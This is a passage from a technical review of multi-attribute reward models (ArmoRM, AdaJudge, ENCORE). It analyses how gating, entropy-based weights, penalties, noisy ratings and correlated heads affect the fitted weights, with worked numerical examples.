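The heads with fixed weights account for 1.3 points of the total gain, and the gate accounts for the other 4.1. Nearly all of the gate's contribution comes from Chat-Hard and Reasoning. Safety, the attribute that Wang and colleagues used to motivate the design, improved by only 2.0 points, and Chat fell by 2.5. Fixed weights may already work well for safety if the safety head's score differences are large on dangerous requests and small elsewhere.

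The test shows that the gate improved the ranking, but not how. The gate may have learned sensible trade-offs, such as giving correctness more weight for mathematics prompts. It may also have found combinations of heads that happen to rank a certain type of pair correctly, regardless of which attributes the heads are named after.

### Do the names mean anything?

One of the researchers' examples points to the less reassuring explanation. A user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the largest weight, 0.199, goes to code complexity. The next largest in absolute value are −0.109 for verbosity, after the correction, and 0.079 for instruction following. Code complexity is not a sensible main criterion for a list of synonyms, and its head learned only from coding answers, so its score for such a list has no clear meaning. But if that score tends to be higher for the responses annotators choose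 on similar prompts, giving it more weight lowers the loss. Its influence may still be small, because a head that gives most lists of synonyms about the same score hardly affects their ranking.

To test whether a head measures the attribute it is named after, researchers need pairs of responses that differ on that attribute and little else. They can select such pairs using ratings like those in HelpSteer2, for instance two responses far apart on complexity but close on the other four attributes. The complexity head should rank these pairs correctly, and more often than the other heads do. Ordinary preference labels are a poor test because if annotators don't care about verbosity, even a perfect verbosity head will agree with their choices only about half the time.

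Nadaf examined ArmoRM's internal workings. The backbone has 32 layers with two components each, and every component adds a vector to a running total that becomes the final vector. Because the heads are linear, their scores split exactly into one contribution per component, plus one from the input. Nadaf replaced each component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, one component at a time, and compared the resulting change in score with that component's contribution.

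For ArmoRM, the rank correlation between the two methods' orderings of the 64 components was −0.28 on a helpfulness pair, 0.13 on a correctness pair and 0.08 on a safety pair, averaging about −0.03. The orderings would be similar if the contributions showed what the score depends on, so even an exact breakdown of a score can be a poor guide to what would change it. This is only tentative evidence, because it comes from one pair of each type.

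They also provide little evidence about the gate. By default, Nadaf's software represents ArmoRM by the plain average of its 19 heads, without the prompt-dependent weights. Nadaf found that the gap between preferred and rejected responses emerged at more varied depths in ArmoRM than in Skywork-Reward, a reward model with a single head, and he took this as a sign of a gated design. If the measurement used the default average, the variation must come from the backbone or the heads.

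### Heads that get no weight

A gate can rank pairs well while giving a named head almost no weight. For example, if the honesty and truthfulness heads produce nearly identical scores, the gate can put their combined weight on one of them with little effect on the reward. The same can happen with helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

The gate can also learn to ignore the safety head. If most unsafe responses in the training pairs also score low on overall quality, the reward model can rank those pairs correctly without using the safety score. It may then fail when the unsafe response scores higher on overall quality, as a fluent, accurate and complete answer to a request for help with a crime might. Such pairs may be too rare to affect overall accuracy, but a developer can collect them and measure how often the reward model prefers the safer response.

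The way a softmax gate learns can also concentrate the weight on a few heads. Let $d_k$ be the difference between the corrected scores on head $k$, and $\bar d = \sum_j g_j d_j$ their weighted average. The margin is $m = \beta \bar d$, and differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,\beta\, g_k\,(d_k - \bar d).$$

Gradient descent raises $z_k$ when head $k$ favours the chosen response by more than the weighted average does. The size of the increase is proportional to $g_k$, the head's current weight, so for the same value of $d_k$, a head with a weight of 0.2 gets 200 times the increase of a head with a weight of 0.001. Heads that predict the labels well early in training therefore gain weight quickly, while the weights of the others become so small that they hardly change, even if those heads would be useful later. The gate has collapsed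 when nearly all the weight is on a few inputs for nearly all prompts. The synonyms example shows no sign of this, since the largest weight is only about 0.2, but it is a single prompt.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, add a penalty to the loss to discourage collapse. The inputs to their gate are three internal views of the response, not attributes that people have named. One view is the vector at the last token, another is the average of the vectors over the whole response, and the third is an average with learned weights that can pick out a few important tokens. A separate small network turns each view into a score, and the gate sets the weights $\pi$ for the three scores. The penalty uses the entropy of these weights,

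$$H(\pi) = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k,$$

which is 0 when one view has all the weight and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three have equal weight. The term added to the loss is

$$0.01 \times \max\big(0,\; 0.7 - H(\pi)\big)^2.$$

An even split between two views has an entropy of 0.69, so the penalty almost vanishes even if the third view gets no weight. The penalty is also weak, since complete collapse adds only 0.005 to the loss, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on a tied pair is 0.69. It can therefore make a difference only when the views predict the labels about equally well. Because its gradient also shrinks to zero along with $\pi_k$, the penalty is better at keeping a view in use than at bringing one back.

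In tests with a 4-billion-parameter backbone, the gate gave more weight to the learned average on mathematics and code, and shifted towards the plain average on safety. It gave the last-token view little weight throughout. AdaJudge scored 70.8 on RM-Bench, a test set of response pairs covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, compared with 69.5 for a version that used only the learned average. The main experiments don't include a gate without the entropy penalty, so this gain isn't evidence that the penalty works. Unlike ArmoRM's gate, AdaJudge's also takes the response as input, so two responses to the same prompt can get different weights.

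Miao and colleagues leave the extension to several criteria, such as factuality and helpfulness, to future work. Their entropy penalty might not suit a gate over named heads, because it applies to each prompt separately, and a safety weight near zero is correct for a mathematics question. A developer could instead apply it to the average weights over many prompts, so that a head could have no weight on some prompts if it has weight on others. But entropy depends only on how evenly the weight is spread, so a gate can avoid the penalty by dividing the weight among several overlapping quality heads and giving none to safety.

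## Attributes whose scores do not predict the preference

A head can also end up with no weight because its scores are unrelated to the annotators' choices. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case with ten safety rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the possible values, the less often they matched people's preferences. Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss gives such rules almost no weight, and they propose setting the weights from the spread of the ratings, without fitting.

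### Rating entropy and accuracy

Their measure of spread is rating entropy, which applies the formula in AdaJudge's penalty to the ratings that a head gives. If a share $p_v$ of all responses gets the rating $v$, the head's rating entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same rating. With ten possible ratings, it reaches its maximum of 2.30 nats when all ten are equally common. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm.

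With GPT-4's help, the researchers picked the ten rules that seemed most critical and representative from a pool of 100 safety rules. One rule, for example, is that a response should not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. They then took about 70,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a second public dataset of human choices about safety. Llama3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, rated each response on its own against each rule, producing about 1.4 million ratings. A rule's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred also got the higher rating.

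Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. Each correlation comes from only ten points, and the 95% confidence interval for the HH-RLHF figure runs from −0.96 to −0.45. The rules also aren't independent observations, because the same model rated the same responses on all of them. The other 90 rules in the pool would be a good test of whether the pattern holds.

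Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct rated the full HH-RLHF dataset of 170,000 pairs. That result is harder to interpret because, for most pairs, Anthropic, which built the dataset, asked annotators which response was more helpful. A safety rule can have low accuracy on such pairs even if the model applies it perfectly.

The paper offers two explanations for the pattern. One is that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses. The other is that human annotators are "low-entropy raters", more decisive and consistent than language models. The preference data can't confirm the second explanation, because the annotators only chose between responses and never rated them on the ten rules. The pattern might also come from vague rules. If it's unclear whether a rule applies to a response, a language model may give the response a middling rating that depends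 on tone or length, and the ratings then spread out for reasons unrelated to safety. In that case, the high entropy comes from a badly worded rule, and rewriting the rule would help more than reducing its weight.

### Why the fit gives an unrelated head no weight

The paper's theorem concerns a fixed set of weights fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair adds $-(1-\sigma(m))\,d_k$ to the gradient for head $k$. If all the weights start at zero, $1-\sigma(m)$ is 0.5 for every pair. If a head scores the rejected response higher as often and by as much as it scores the chosen one higher, its score differences average zero, so its average gradient is zero and its weight doesn't move.

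As the other weights grow, $1-\sigma(m)$ starts to vary from pair to pair. But if $d_k$ is independent of the other heads' score differences, it's also independent of this factor, and the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(m))\,d_k\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\sigma(m)\big]\;\mathbb{E}[d_k] = 0.$$

When an attribute's scores do not predict the preference, the gradient for its weight stays near zero throughout training. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that a weight that starts at or near zero is still small when the fit converges.

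This proof depends on where the weight starts. If the weight is well above zero, the head affects the margin, so $1-\sigma(m)$ and $d_k$ are no longer independent. Suppose the other heads give every pair a margin of 1, and head $k$, with a weight of 1, adds or subtracts 1 at random. Half of the margins are then 2, where $1-\sigma(m)$ is 0.12, and half are 0, where it is 0.50. The pairs in which the head subtracts 1 therefore count for more, so the average gradient is 0.19, and gradient descent lowers the weight.

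A cleaner argument uses convexity and doesn't depend on the starting point. Let $m'$ be the margin from all the other heads, so that $m = m' + w_k d_k$. Suppose that among pairs with the same score differences on the other heads, $d_k$ averages zero. Because the loss $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ is convex, its average over several margins is at least as large as its value at the average margin. For pairs with the same $m'$, this gives

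$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m' + w_k d_k)\big] \;\ge\; \ell\big(m' + w_k\,\mathbb{E}[d_k]\big) = \ell(m').$$

The right-hand side is the loss with $w_k = 0$. Whatever the other weights are, any other value of $w_k$ gives a higher loss, unless the head's score differences are all zero, in which case $w_k$ has no effect. A fit that runs to convergence therefore reaches $w_k = 0$ from any starting weights. In the example, the average loss is 0.41 with a weight of 1 on the random head and 0.31 with a weight of 0.

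These averages describe an unlimited supply of pairs. In a finite sample, a useless head will agree with the labels slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and it gets a small weight by chance. The standard error of a fitted weight is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_n \sigma(m_n)(1-\sigma(m_n))\,d_{nk}^2}},$$

provided that the head isn't strongly correlated with the others. If score differences are typically about 1 in size and $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is about 0.2, the standard error is 0.16 with 200 pairs and 0.008 with 70,000. A fitted weight of 0.1 is therefore no evidence of a real preference in the small sample but strong evidence in the large one.

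The condition about the other heads matters because a head that does not predict the labels on its own can still need a large weight. Suppose that annotators care only about correctness, and that the chosen response is always more correct by 0.5. The correctness head is biased toward length, so it adds the difference in length to the true difference in correctness. The chosen response is longer by 1 in half of the pairs and shorter by 1 in the other half.

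| Pairs | Correctness head | Length head | Correctness minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chosen response shorter | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Each head ranks only half of the pairs correctly. With a weight of 1 on correctness and −1 on length, the reward ranks all of them correctly, because the length head cancels the correctness head's bias. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A developer who tests each head separately and drops those with an accuracy near 50% would lose the length head, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit would give it a negative weight.

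### High entropy and useless ratings

Li and colleagues state the theorem for a "maximally entropic" rule, by which they mean that the rule does not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. These are two different properties. The proof relies only on the ratings being unrelated to the label, not on their entropy, as some simple cases with ratings from 1 to 10 illustrate. The accuracy column follows the paper's formula for reward models, which counts a tie as an error.

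| Ratings | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected get 2 and 1, 4 and 3, 6 and 5, 8 and 7, or 10 and 9, equally often | 2.30 | 100% |
| Every rating is random | 2.30 | 45% |
| Chosen gets 10, rejected gets 1 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Every response gets 10 | 0 | 0% |

The head in the top row spreads its ratings evenly and always scores the preferred response higher, so the Bradley-Terry fit would give it a large weight. The head in the bottom row has the lowest possible entropy. Its score differences are all zero, so it is no use for ranking. Its weight has no effect on the loss and stays at its initial value unless the developer penalises large weights.

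Entropy can't separate the top two rows because it pools the ratings of all responses and discards which response in a pair got which rating. Swapping the two ratings in every pair of the top row would leave the entropy at 2.30 and cut the accuracy from 100% to 0%.

The AAAI conference version of the paper adds a remark that extends the theorem to any rule whose ratings contain a large noisy component and describes entropy as "a smooth proxy for informativeness". The claim about noise is reasonable, because the best weight on a head is usually smaller when random errors make up more of its score differences. But the theorem can't establish whether noisy rules have higher entropy than informative ones, which is an empirical question. The evidence for that link is the correlations across ten rules.

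The link may not extend beyond safety to ratings of general quality. In HelpSteer2, coherence ratings vary only about half as much as correctness ratings. Coherence therefore probably has the lower entropy, and weights based on entropy would favour it. Yet the dataset's creators gave coherence a weight of only 0.45, against 0.8 for correctness. Correctness ratings vary because answers do differ in correctness.

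### Setting weights from entropy

ENCORE, short for "entropy-penalized compositional rewarding", first trains a reward model with one head per rule on the ratings from Llama3-70B-Instruct. It then computes each rule's entropy from the same ratings and sets the weights to

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}.$$

The weights are positive, sum to 1 and are the same for every prompt. The constant $\tau$, which defaults to 2, controls how strongly the formula penalises entropy. A very large $\tau$ gives nearly equal weights, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the rule with the lowest entropy.

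With ENCORE's default setting, one extra nat of entropy multiplies a rule's weight by $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, which is a mild penalty. If ten rules have entropies spaced evenly over a range of one nat, their weights run from 12.7% down to 7.7%, compared with 10% each under equal weighting. If nine rules have the same entropy and a tenth, with completely random ratings, has one nat more, the random rule still gets 6.3%, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit would give it zero weight. The theorem therefore doesn't justify ENCORE's weights, even for a rule that meets the theorem's conditions.

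A smaller $\tau$ would bring the weight on a random rule closer to zero, but it would also shift weight to rules that rarely distinguish between responses. At $\tau = 0.2$, a rule that every response satisfies would get more than 99% of the weight when combined with nine rules that each have an entropy of 1.5. Its constant score wouldn't change the order of the responses, but the differences in reward would shrink to a tiny fraction of their former size.

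The formula also doesn't account for how far apart a head's ratings are, because entropy depends only on how often each rating occurs. A head with a lower weight can therefore still have more influence on the reward if its scores vary more. Suppose one head's scores are spread evenly over the ten values from 0.1 to 1.0, and another's are 0.9 half the time and 1.0 the other half. Their entropies are 2.30 and 0.69, so ENCORE gives the first head less than half the weight of the second. But the first head's scores have a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.05 for the second, so it still has about 2.6 times the influence.

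The weights also depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose a privacy rule has only two ratings, kept and broken. Its entropy is 0.06 if 1% of responses break the rule and 0.69 if half of them do. Adding many requests for people's home addresses to the dataset would probably make violations more common. ENCORE would then lower the weight on privacy by about a quarter relative to the other rules, although most developers who add such prompts want to raise it.

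The method is practical because its weights need no preference labels and are trivial to calculate, so a developer with ratings but no comparisons can use it immediately. This advantage is smaller when labels are available, because fitting ten weights to them also takes only seconds.

### Results on RewardBench

Li and colleagues tested ENCORE on the five tasks in RewardBench's Safety category. In four of them, with 490 pairs in total, the better response is a refusal. In the fifth, with 250 pairs, the better response answers a request that only looks dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. All the ten-head methods started from the weights of the Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward, a single-head model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Do Not Answer" is one of the four refusal tasks.

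| Method | Do Not Answer | Requests that deserve an answer | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, without Skywork weights | 84.5 | 13.6 | 66.6 |
| Single head, with Skywork weights | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| One rule picked at random | 66.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Ten heads, random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, gating network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
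| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The single head without Skywork weights did about as well as a rule that always prefers the refusal, which would pass 490 of the 740 pairs (66.2%). ENCORE's 22-point lead over this head is weak evidence about how to combine attributes, because ENCORE started from Skywork-Reward's trained weights. Its lead over a single head with the same starting weights is 5.8 points.

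Equal weighting is the most informative comparison because it uses the same ten heads. ENCORE beats it by 3.0 points, or about 22 pairs, with about 17 from Do Not Answer and 5 from the requests that deserve an answer. On the other three tasks, every method that used all ten heads scored at least 97%, which left almost no room for improvement. ENCORE's weights are probably not far from equal, so most of the pairs that changed order were probably close to ties. If the two methods made independent errors, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. Their errors overlap because they share the same heads, so the real uncertainty is likely smaller. However, a gain that comes mostly from one task with 136 pairs may not carry over to other prompts.

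The gating network scored 2.5 points below ENCORE overall, even though it learned from preference labels. It did slightly better on requests that deserve an answer and much worse on Do Not Answer. Averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy worked better than picking rules at random but not as well as weighting all ten, so the high-entropy rules still contributed something. If their ratings had been pure noise, dropping them should have helped.

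The results do not include the method the theorem describes, which is one fixed set of weights fitted to the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. Fitting these weights would show whether the high-entropy rules get weights near zero, and whether entropy weights do better than fitted ones when both use the same heads. A developer choosing between the two methods most needs the second comparison.

The paper repeats the test starting instead from FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry reward model that also supplied ArmoRM's backbone, but two of the averages it reports are wrong. The 2025 preprint lists ENCORE's five task scores twice, with an average of 87.3 in one place and 83.1 in the other, and the AAAI version gives 83.1. Weighting each task by its number of pairs reproduces the averages in the main results. Here, the same calculation gives 87.3 for ENCORE and 76.7 for equal weights, which the paper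 reports as 77.7. With both figures corrected, ENCORE leads equal weighting by more than ten points instead of about five.

Equal weights were an unusually weak baseline in this test, scoring below random weights (80.6) and even a single random rule (78.1). In the ArmoRM experiments, the original FsfairX model scored 87.8 on RewardBench's Safety category without any of this training. A single head that started from FsfairX and then trained on the 70,000 pairs scored 79.3. In this case, ENCORE's weights seem to have avoided most of the damage from further training without improving on the original model.

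No independent group appears to have repeated the entropy analysis or published a detailed criticism of it. A replication could start with a newer test set, such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026), which uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from existing tests. Malik and colleagues report that scores on it correlate strongly with reward models' performance in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. A replication should also use ratings from a different family of language models and include attributes other than safety.

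### When annotators ignored a rule

If a head's scores are unrelated to the preference labels, a weight of zero correctly reflects the annotators' preferences, but the designers may still want the attribute to count. The labels alone can't show whether the head failed to measure the attribute or the annotators ignored it.

Suppose a hospital is building a chatbot and hires doctors to compare its responses. The doctors choose the response with the better medical advice and ignore whether it reveals another patient's details. A privacy head predicts their choices with about 50% accuracy, and the fit gives it no weight. The hospital can't accept a reward that ignores privacy, because it has a legal duty to protect those details.

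Before raising the weight, the hospital should check that the head works. It can write pairs of responses that give the same medical advice, with one response in each pair naming another patient. If the head ranks 95% of these pairs correctly, the doctors ignored privacy and the hospital can reasonably set the weight itself, or fit it to policy-based rankings as Mu and colleagues did.

If the privacy head ranks only about half of the test pairs correctly, a larger weight on it would make the reward worse. Suppose the other heads give the better response a margin of 1, and the privacy head's score difference is 1 or −1 at random. With a weight of 2 on privacy, the margin becomes 3 or −1, so the worse response gets the higher reward half the time. The hospital needs a better privacy head before any weight on it can protect patients.

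ENCORE doesn't use preference labels to set weights, so the doctors' choices would not affect the weight of either head. If the privacy ratings were nearly all the same, the privacy head would keep a high weight even though the doctors ignored privacy. That might suit the hospital, but a broken head that gives nearly every response the same rating would also keep a high weight. Entropy can't replace the test pairs, because it doesn't measure what the annotators wanted or whether a head recognises a violation.

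## Useful attributes that still get too little weight

A head can predict the annotators' choices well and still get too little weight. Some possible causes bias the fit, so the weight stays wrong even with more pairs. Others make the weight noisier, which more pairs would fix, or slow the fit down, which more training would fix.

### Units

An attribute head may have a small weight only because its scores are on a large scale, since halving the scores doubles the fitted weight and leaves the head's influence unchanged. For example, a safety head that scores from 0 to 100, with a weight of 0.02 and a typical difference of 30 between responses, moves the margin by 0.6. A helpfulness head that scores from 0 to 4, with a weight of 0.5 and a typical difference of 0.8, moves it by only 0.4, although its weight is 25 times as large.

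The remedy is to standardise each head's score differences by dividing them by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference). Standardising usually also subtracts the mean, but that would be a mistake when the differences are written as chosen minus rejected. If the chosen response is safer by 0.3 on average, subtracting that 0.3 would remove the evidence that annotators favour safety.

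Without a penalty, standardising makes the weights easier to compare but doesn't change the fitted reward. If a head gives nearly every response the same score, the root mean square is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the head's noise. This matters if the developer later sets weights by hand or adds a penalty.

### Weights that must sum to 1

Some developers want weights they can read as percentages, so they require them to be non-negative and sum to 1. If every attribute score is between 0 and 1, the rewards of two responses can then differ by at most 1, which caps the predicted preference at $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If annotators choose the much safer response 95% of the time, no permitted weights can reproduce that rate.

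The constraint also distorts the ratio between the weights. Near a margin of zero, the Bradley-Terry loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

Let $\mu$ be the vector of mean score differences and $M$ the matrix whose entries are the averages of $d_j d_k$. Minimising the average of this approximation gives the weights $w = 2M^{-1}\mu$. Suppose that two uncorrelated heads have mean differences of 0.08 and 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The free weights are then about 3.3 and 2.0. (The approximation is a little low. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the exact weights are 4.0 and 2.5, which have nearly the same ratio.)

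When the weights must sum to 1, the fit gives 1 to the first head and 0 to the second. The margins are so small that the loss is almost linear in the weights. Near zero, each unit of weight lowers the loss by 0.040 on the first head and by 0.025 on the second, so the loss falls most when all the weight goes to the first. At weights of 1 and 0, the slopes are 0.028 and 0.024, so moving weight to the second head would still raise the loss. Yet the second head is useful, because adding it raises the share of pairs ranked correctly from 66% to 68% if the differences are normally distributed.

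This is a bias that more pairs or more training won't remove. The bias also depends on the units of the scores. If the same heads scored from 0 to 10, the free weights would sum to less than 1, and the constrained fit would keep both heads.

Multiplying the whole weighted sum by a free scale, as ArmoRM does, solves the problem. In the example, the scale would be 5.3 and the weights 0.62 and 0.38. The scale is an extra parameter that can grow without limit on separable data, so a developer who uses the reward in reinforcement learning needs to fix its size afterwards.

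### Rare attributes and penalties

A penalty on large weights keeps a fit stable, but it can push the weight of a rare, decisive attribute almost to zero. Such penalties are still common. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, adds one when fitting Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons between a coding agent's attempts at a task.

Suppose a developer fits two heads, each on its own, and adds a penalty of $0.005w^2$ to the average loss per pair.

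| | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the scores differ | 1% | 100% |
| Size of the difference | 1 | 0.2 |
| How often annotators choose the higher-scoring response | 95% | 70% |
| Weight without a penalty | 2.94 | 4.24 |
| Weight with the penalty | 0.36 | 2.01 |
| Weight with the penalty after standardising, in the original units | 2.51 | 4.05 |

For safety, the 99% of pairs with no difference have the same loss whatever the weight is. The part that depends on $w$ is

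$$0.01\,\big[0.95\log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.05\log(1+e^{w})\big] + 0.005w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(w) + w = 0.95$, so $w \approx 0.36$. Without the penalty, the equation is $\sigma(w) = 0.95$, so $w \approx 2.94$. Because the safety attribute is rare, the evidence about it contributes only a hundredth of the average loss, while the penalty applies in full.

The smaller weight can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose response A is safer by 1 and response B is more helpful by 0.2. With the unpenalised weights, A's reward is higher by 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.09. With the penalised weights, B's reward is higher by 0.04, even though B is less safe.

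Without a penalty, rarity adds noise to an attribute's weight but no lasting bias, as long as the heads measure what annotators respond to and annotators make the same trade-off on every pair. With 20,000 pairs, only 200 provide information about safety, and the standard error of its weight is 0.32, compared with 0.08 for helpfulness. With 2,000 pairs, only 20 do. There is a 36% chance that annotators chose the safer response in all 20, and the weight then grows without limit. A small sample can therefore over-weight a rare attribute as well as under-weight it.

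A lighter penalty reduces the bias but makes all the weights noisier. In the example, a penalty one-tenth as strong gives safety a weight of 1.43. Cross-validation may not select the lighter penalty, because it averages over all pairs and safety matters in only 1% of them.

Standardising works better here. The root mean square of the safety differences is 0.1, so dividing by it turns a difference of 1 into 10. A weight one-tenth as large then has the same effect on the margin and is penalised less.

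Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out this effect for linear regression with yes-or-no features. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the feature is present, $n$ the number of cases and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on squared weights. If the data are free of noise and the features uncorrelated, the fit keeps a fraction

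$$\frac{n\,q(1-q)}{n\,q(1-q) + \lambda}$$

of the true weight. With 1,000 cases and a $\lambda$ of 100, that is 71% for a feature present in half the cases and 9% for one present in 1%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raises both figures to 91%. Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1, which developers often do with attribute scores, makes no difference to a yes-or-no rule, because its scores already run from 0 to 1.

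The lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, can remove a rare feature altogether. Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 cases with 1,000 features, 20 of which had a true weight of 1. Without rescaling, the fit consistently gave zero weight to a real feature that had the same value in 99% of cases. For the lasso, dividing each feature by its variance instead of its standard deviation corrects this. Rescaling makes the estimate noisier, and the noise grows as the feature becomes rarer.

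Developers can also oversample decisive pairs. Including each of the safety pairs 20 times raises their share from 1% to 17% and the penalised safety weight from 0.36 to 1.72. The copies contain no new information, so standard errors that treat them as new data will be too small. The developer also has to choose the pairs by the size of the safety difference and not by the label, because copying only the pairs in which the safer response won would exaggerate how often annotators prefer safety. If annotators trade safety against helpfulness differently on dangerous prompts, oversampling those prompts also moves the fixed weights towards the trade-off they make there, which the developer may not want.

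### Noisy scores

Random errors in a head's scores bias its weight towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the error is unrelated to the true value, a linear regression on a single noisy input returns the true weight multiplied by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of the true values}}{\text{variance of the true values} + \text{variance of the errors}}.$$

In logistic regression, and therefore in a Bradley-Terry fit, the factor is only approximate. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the approximation applies when the input's effect is small to moderate or the error is small.

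Human ratings are noisy enough for this to matter. *Poolwise* (2026) estimated the reliability of a single annotator's ratings in HelpSteer2 by comparing one annotator with the others. The estimates were 0.63 for correctness, 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. If we take these as rough values of $\lambda$, a fit to one annotator's ratings would keep 63% of the true weight on correctness but only 26% on coherence. Averaging three annotators with independent errors would raise these shares to about 84% and 51%.

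Subtracting one response's score from the other's can make the problem worse. In HelpSteer2, the complexity ratings of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.65, while the correlation for the other four attributes is close to zero. Much of the variation in complexity therefore comes from the prompt and cancels in the difference, so rating errors make up a larger share of what remains. Some of these errors also cancel if the same annotator rated both responses.

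The attenuated weight underestimates how much annotators care about the attribute, but it is about right for predicting their choices from the noisy scores. Suppose the errors vary as much as the true values, so that the fit halves the weight. Doubling the weight to compensate would also double the noise the attribute adds to the reward, and the reward would rank more pairs incorrectly. It is better to make the scores more accurate. In this example, averaging four ratings per response raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.8, but requires four times as many ratings.

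Correcting the weight does make sense if the developer plans to replace the noisy scores with cleaner ones. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe how to do this when researchers can measure the same thing twice but can never observe its true value. They regress the second measurement on the first, take the slope as an estimate of $\lambda$, and divide the original weight by it. The method assumes the errors in the two measurements are independent. In nutrition research, people who under-report what they eat tend to do so every time, which makes their food diaries look more reliable than they are. A language model that rates the same response twice will also often repeat its mistakes.

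Noise should affect a trained head less than it affects raw ratings. Keogh and White's general method replaces each noisy measurement with its expected true value given everything observed, and a head trained by regression on ratings outputs roughly that value. Random disagreement between annotators averages out if the training set is large enough. The head's own error remains, including random variation on prompts where the attribute isn't relevant.

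That kind of error can greatly reduce a rare attribute's weight. If the earlier safety head, which differs by 1 in 1% of pairs, also differs by 0.1 in a random direction in the other 99%, its weight falls from 2.94 to 0.94 even though the fit has no penalty. A larger weight would add random reward to 99 pairs for each one it helps. The fitted weight is a compromise between the two groups of pairs, and more data won't change it. A developer can treat safety differences below, say, 0.2 as zero, which restores the original weight in this example but ignores any small differences that are real. Weights that depend on the prompt would also help.

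### Correlated heads

Heads tend to agree with one another because, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out, a better response is usually better on several attributes at once. The fit then has trouble telling which of them annotators responded to. If a head has a correlation of $\rho$ with one other head, the variance of its fitted weight is multiplied by

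$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives a variance inflation factor of 5.3, so the standard error is 2.3 times as large. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2. If their score differences are equally correlated, the factor is 9.

Suppose two heads on the same scale each have a true weight of 1, and the standard error of each estimated weight would be 0.3 if the heads were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.69, and a fit could easily return 0.3 for one head and 1.7 for the other. The sum of the two weights is still reliable because its variance is about half what it would be with uncorrelated heads, but the variance of their difference is ten times as large. The reward will therefore rank most pairs correctly and make mistakes mainly on pairs where the two heads disagree.

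Correlation between two attributes, on its own, only makes their estimated weights noisier, and the estimates converge to the true values as more pairs are added. A penalty on squared weights reduces this noise by pulling the two weights together, which biases them if annotators care much more about one attribute. The lasso tends to keep one attribute and drop the other, and a different sample may reverse the choice, so a zero weight from the lasso is weak evidence that an attribute doesn't matter.

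Correlation does cause bias when the scores are noisy. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that attenuation is stronger when the noisy input is correlated with the others, and that the error also affects the others' weights. Suppose safety and helpfulness both have a true weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Helpfulness has no error, while the safety scores have errors with half the variance of the true values. On its own, the safety head would keep 67% of its weight. In a linear regression with both heads, it keeps 28%, and the weight on helpfulness rises to 1.65 because helpfulness serves as a second, less noisy measurement of safety. Even if annotators cared only about safety, helpfulness would get a weight of 0.65. Keogh and White observe that errors in several inputs can bias a weight in either direction.

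Statisticians usually advise dropping one of the correlated inputs or adding a penalty. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* gives a variance inflation factor of 10 as the common sign of a problem, and cites others who use a threshold as low as 3. Dropping an attribute score is risky in a reward model, because two attributes that are correlated in today's responses may stop being correlated once a language model has trained on the reward.

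Another option is to decorrelate the scores by replacing the safety score with the part of it that helpfulness doesn't predict, then fitting weights to the new scores. If the fit has no penalty and allows negative weights, the reward stays the same, since any weighted sum of the old scores is also a weighted sum of the new ones. ArmoRM's verbosity correction does change the reward, because its gate can't output negative weights. The new safety score is also harder to interpret, because a high score means only that a response is safer than its helpfulness would suggest.

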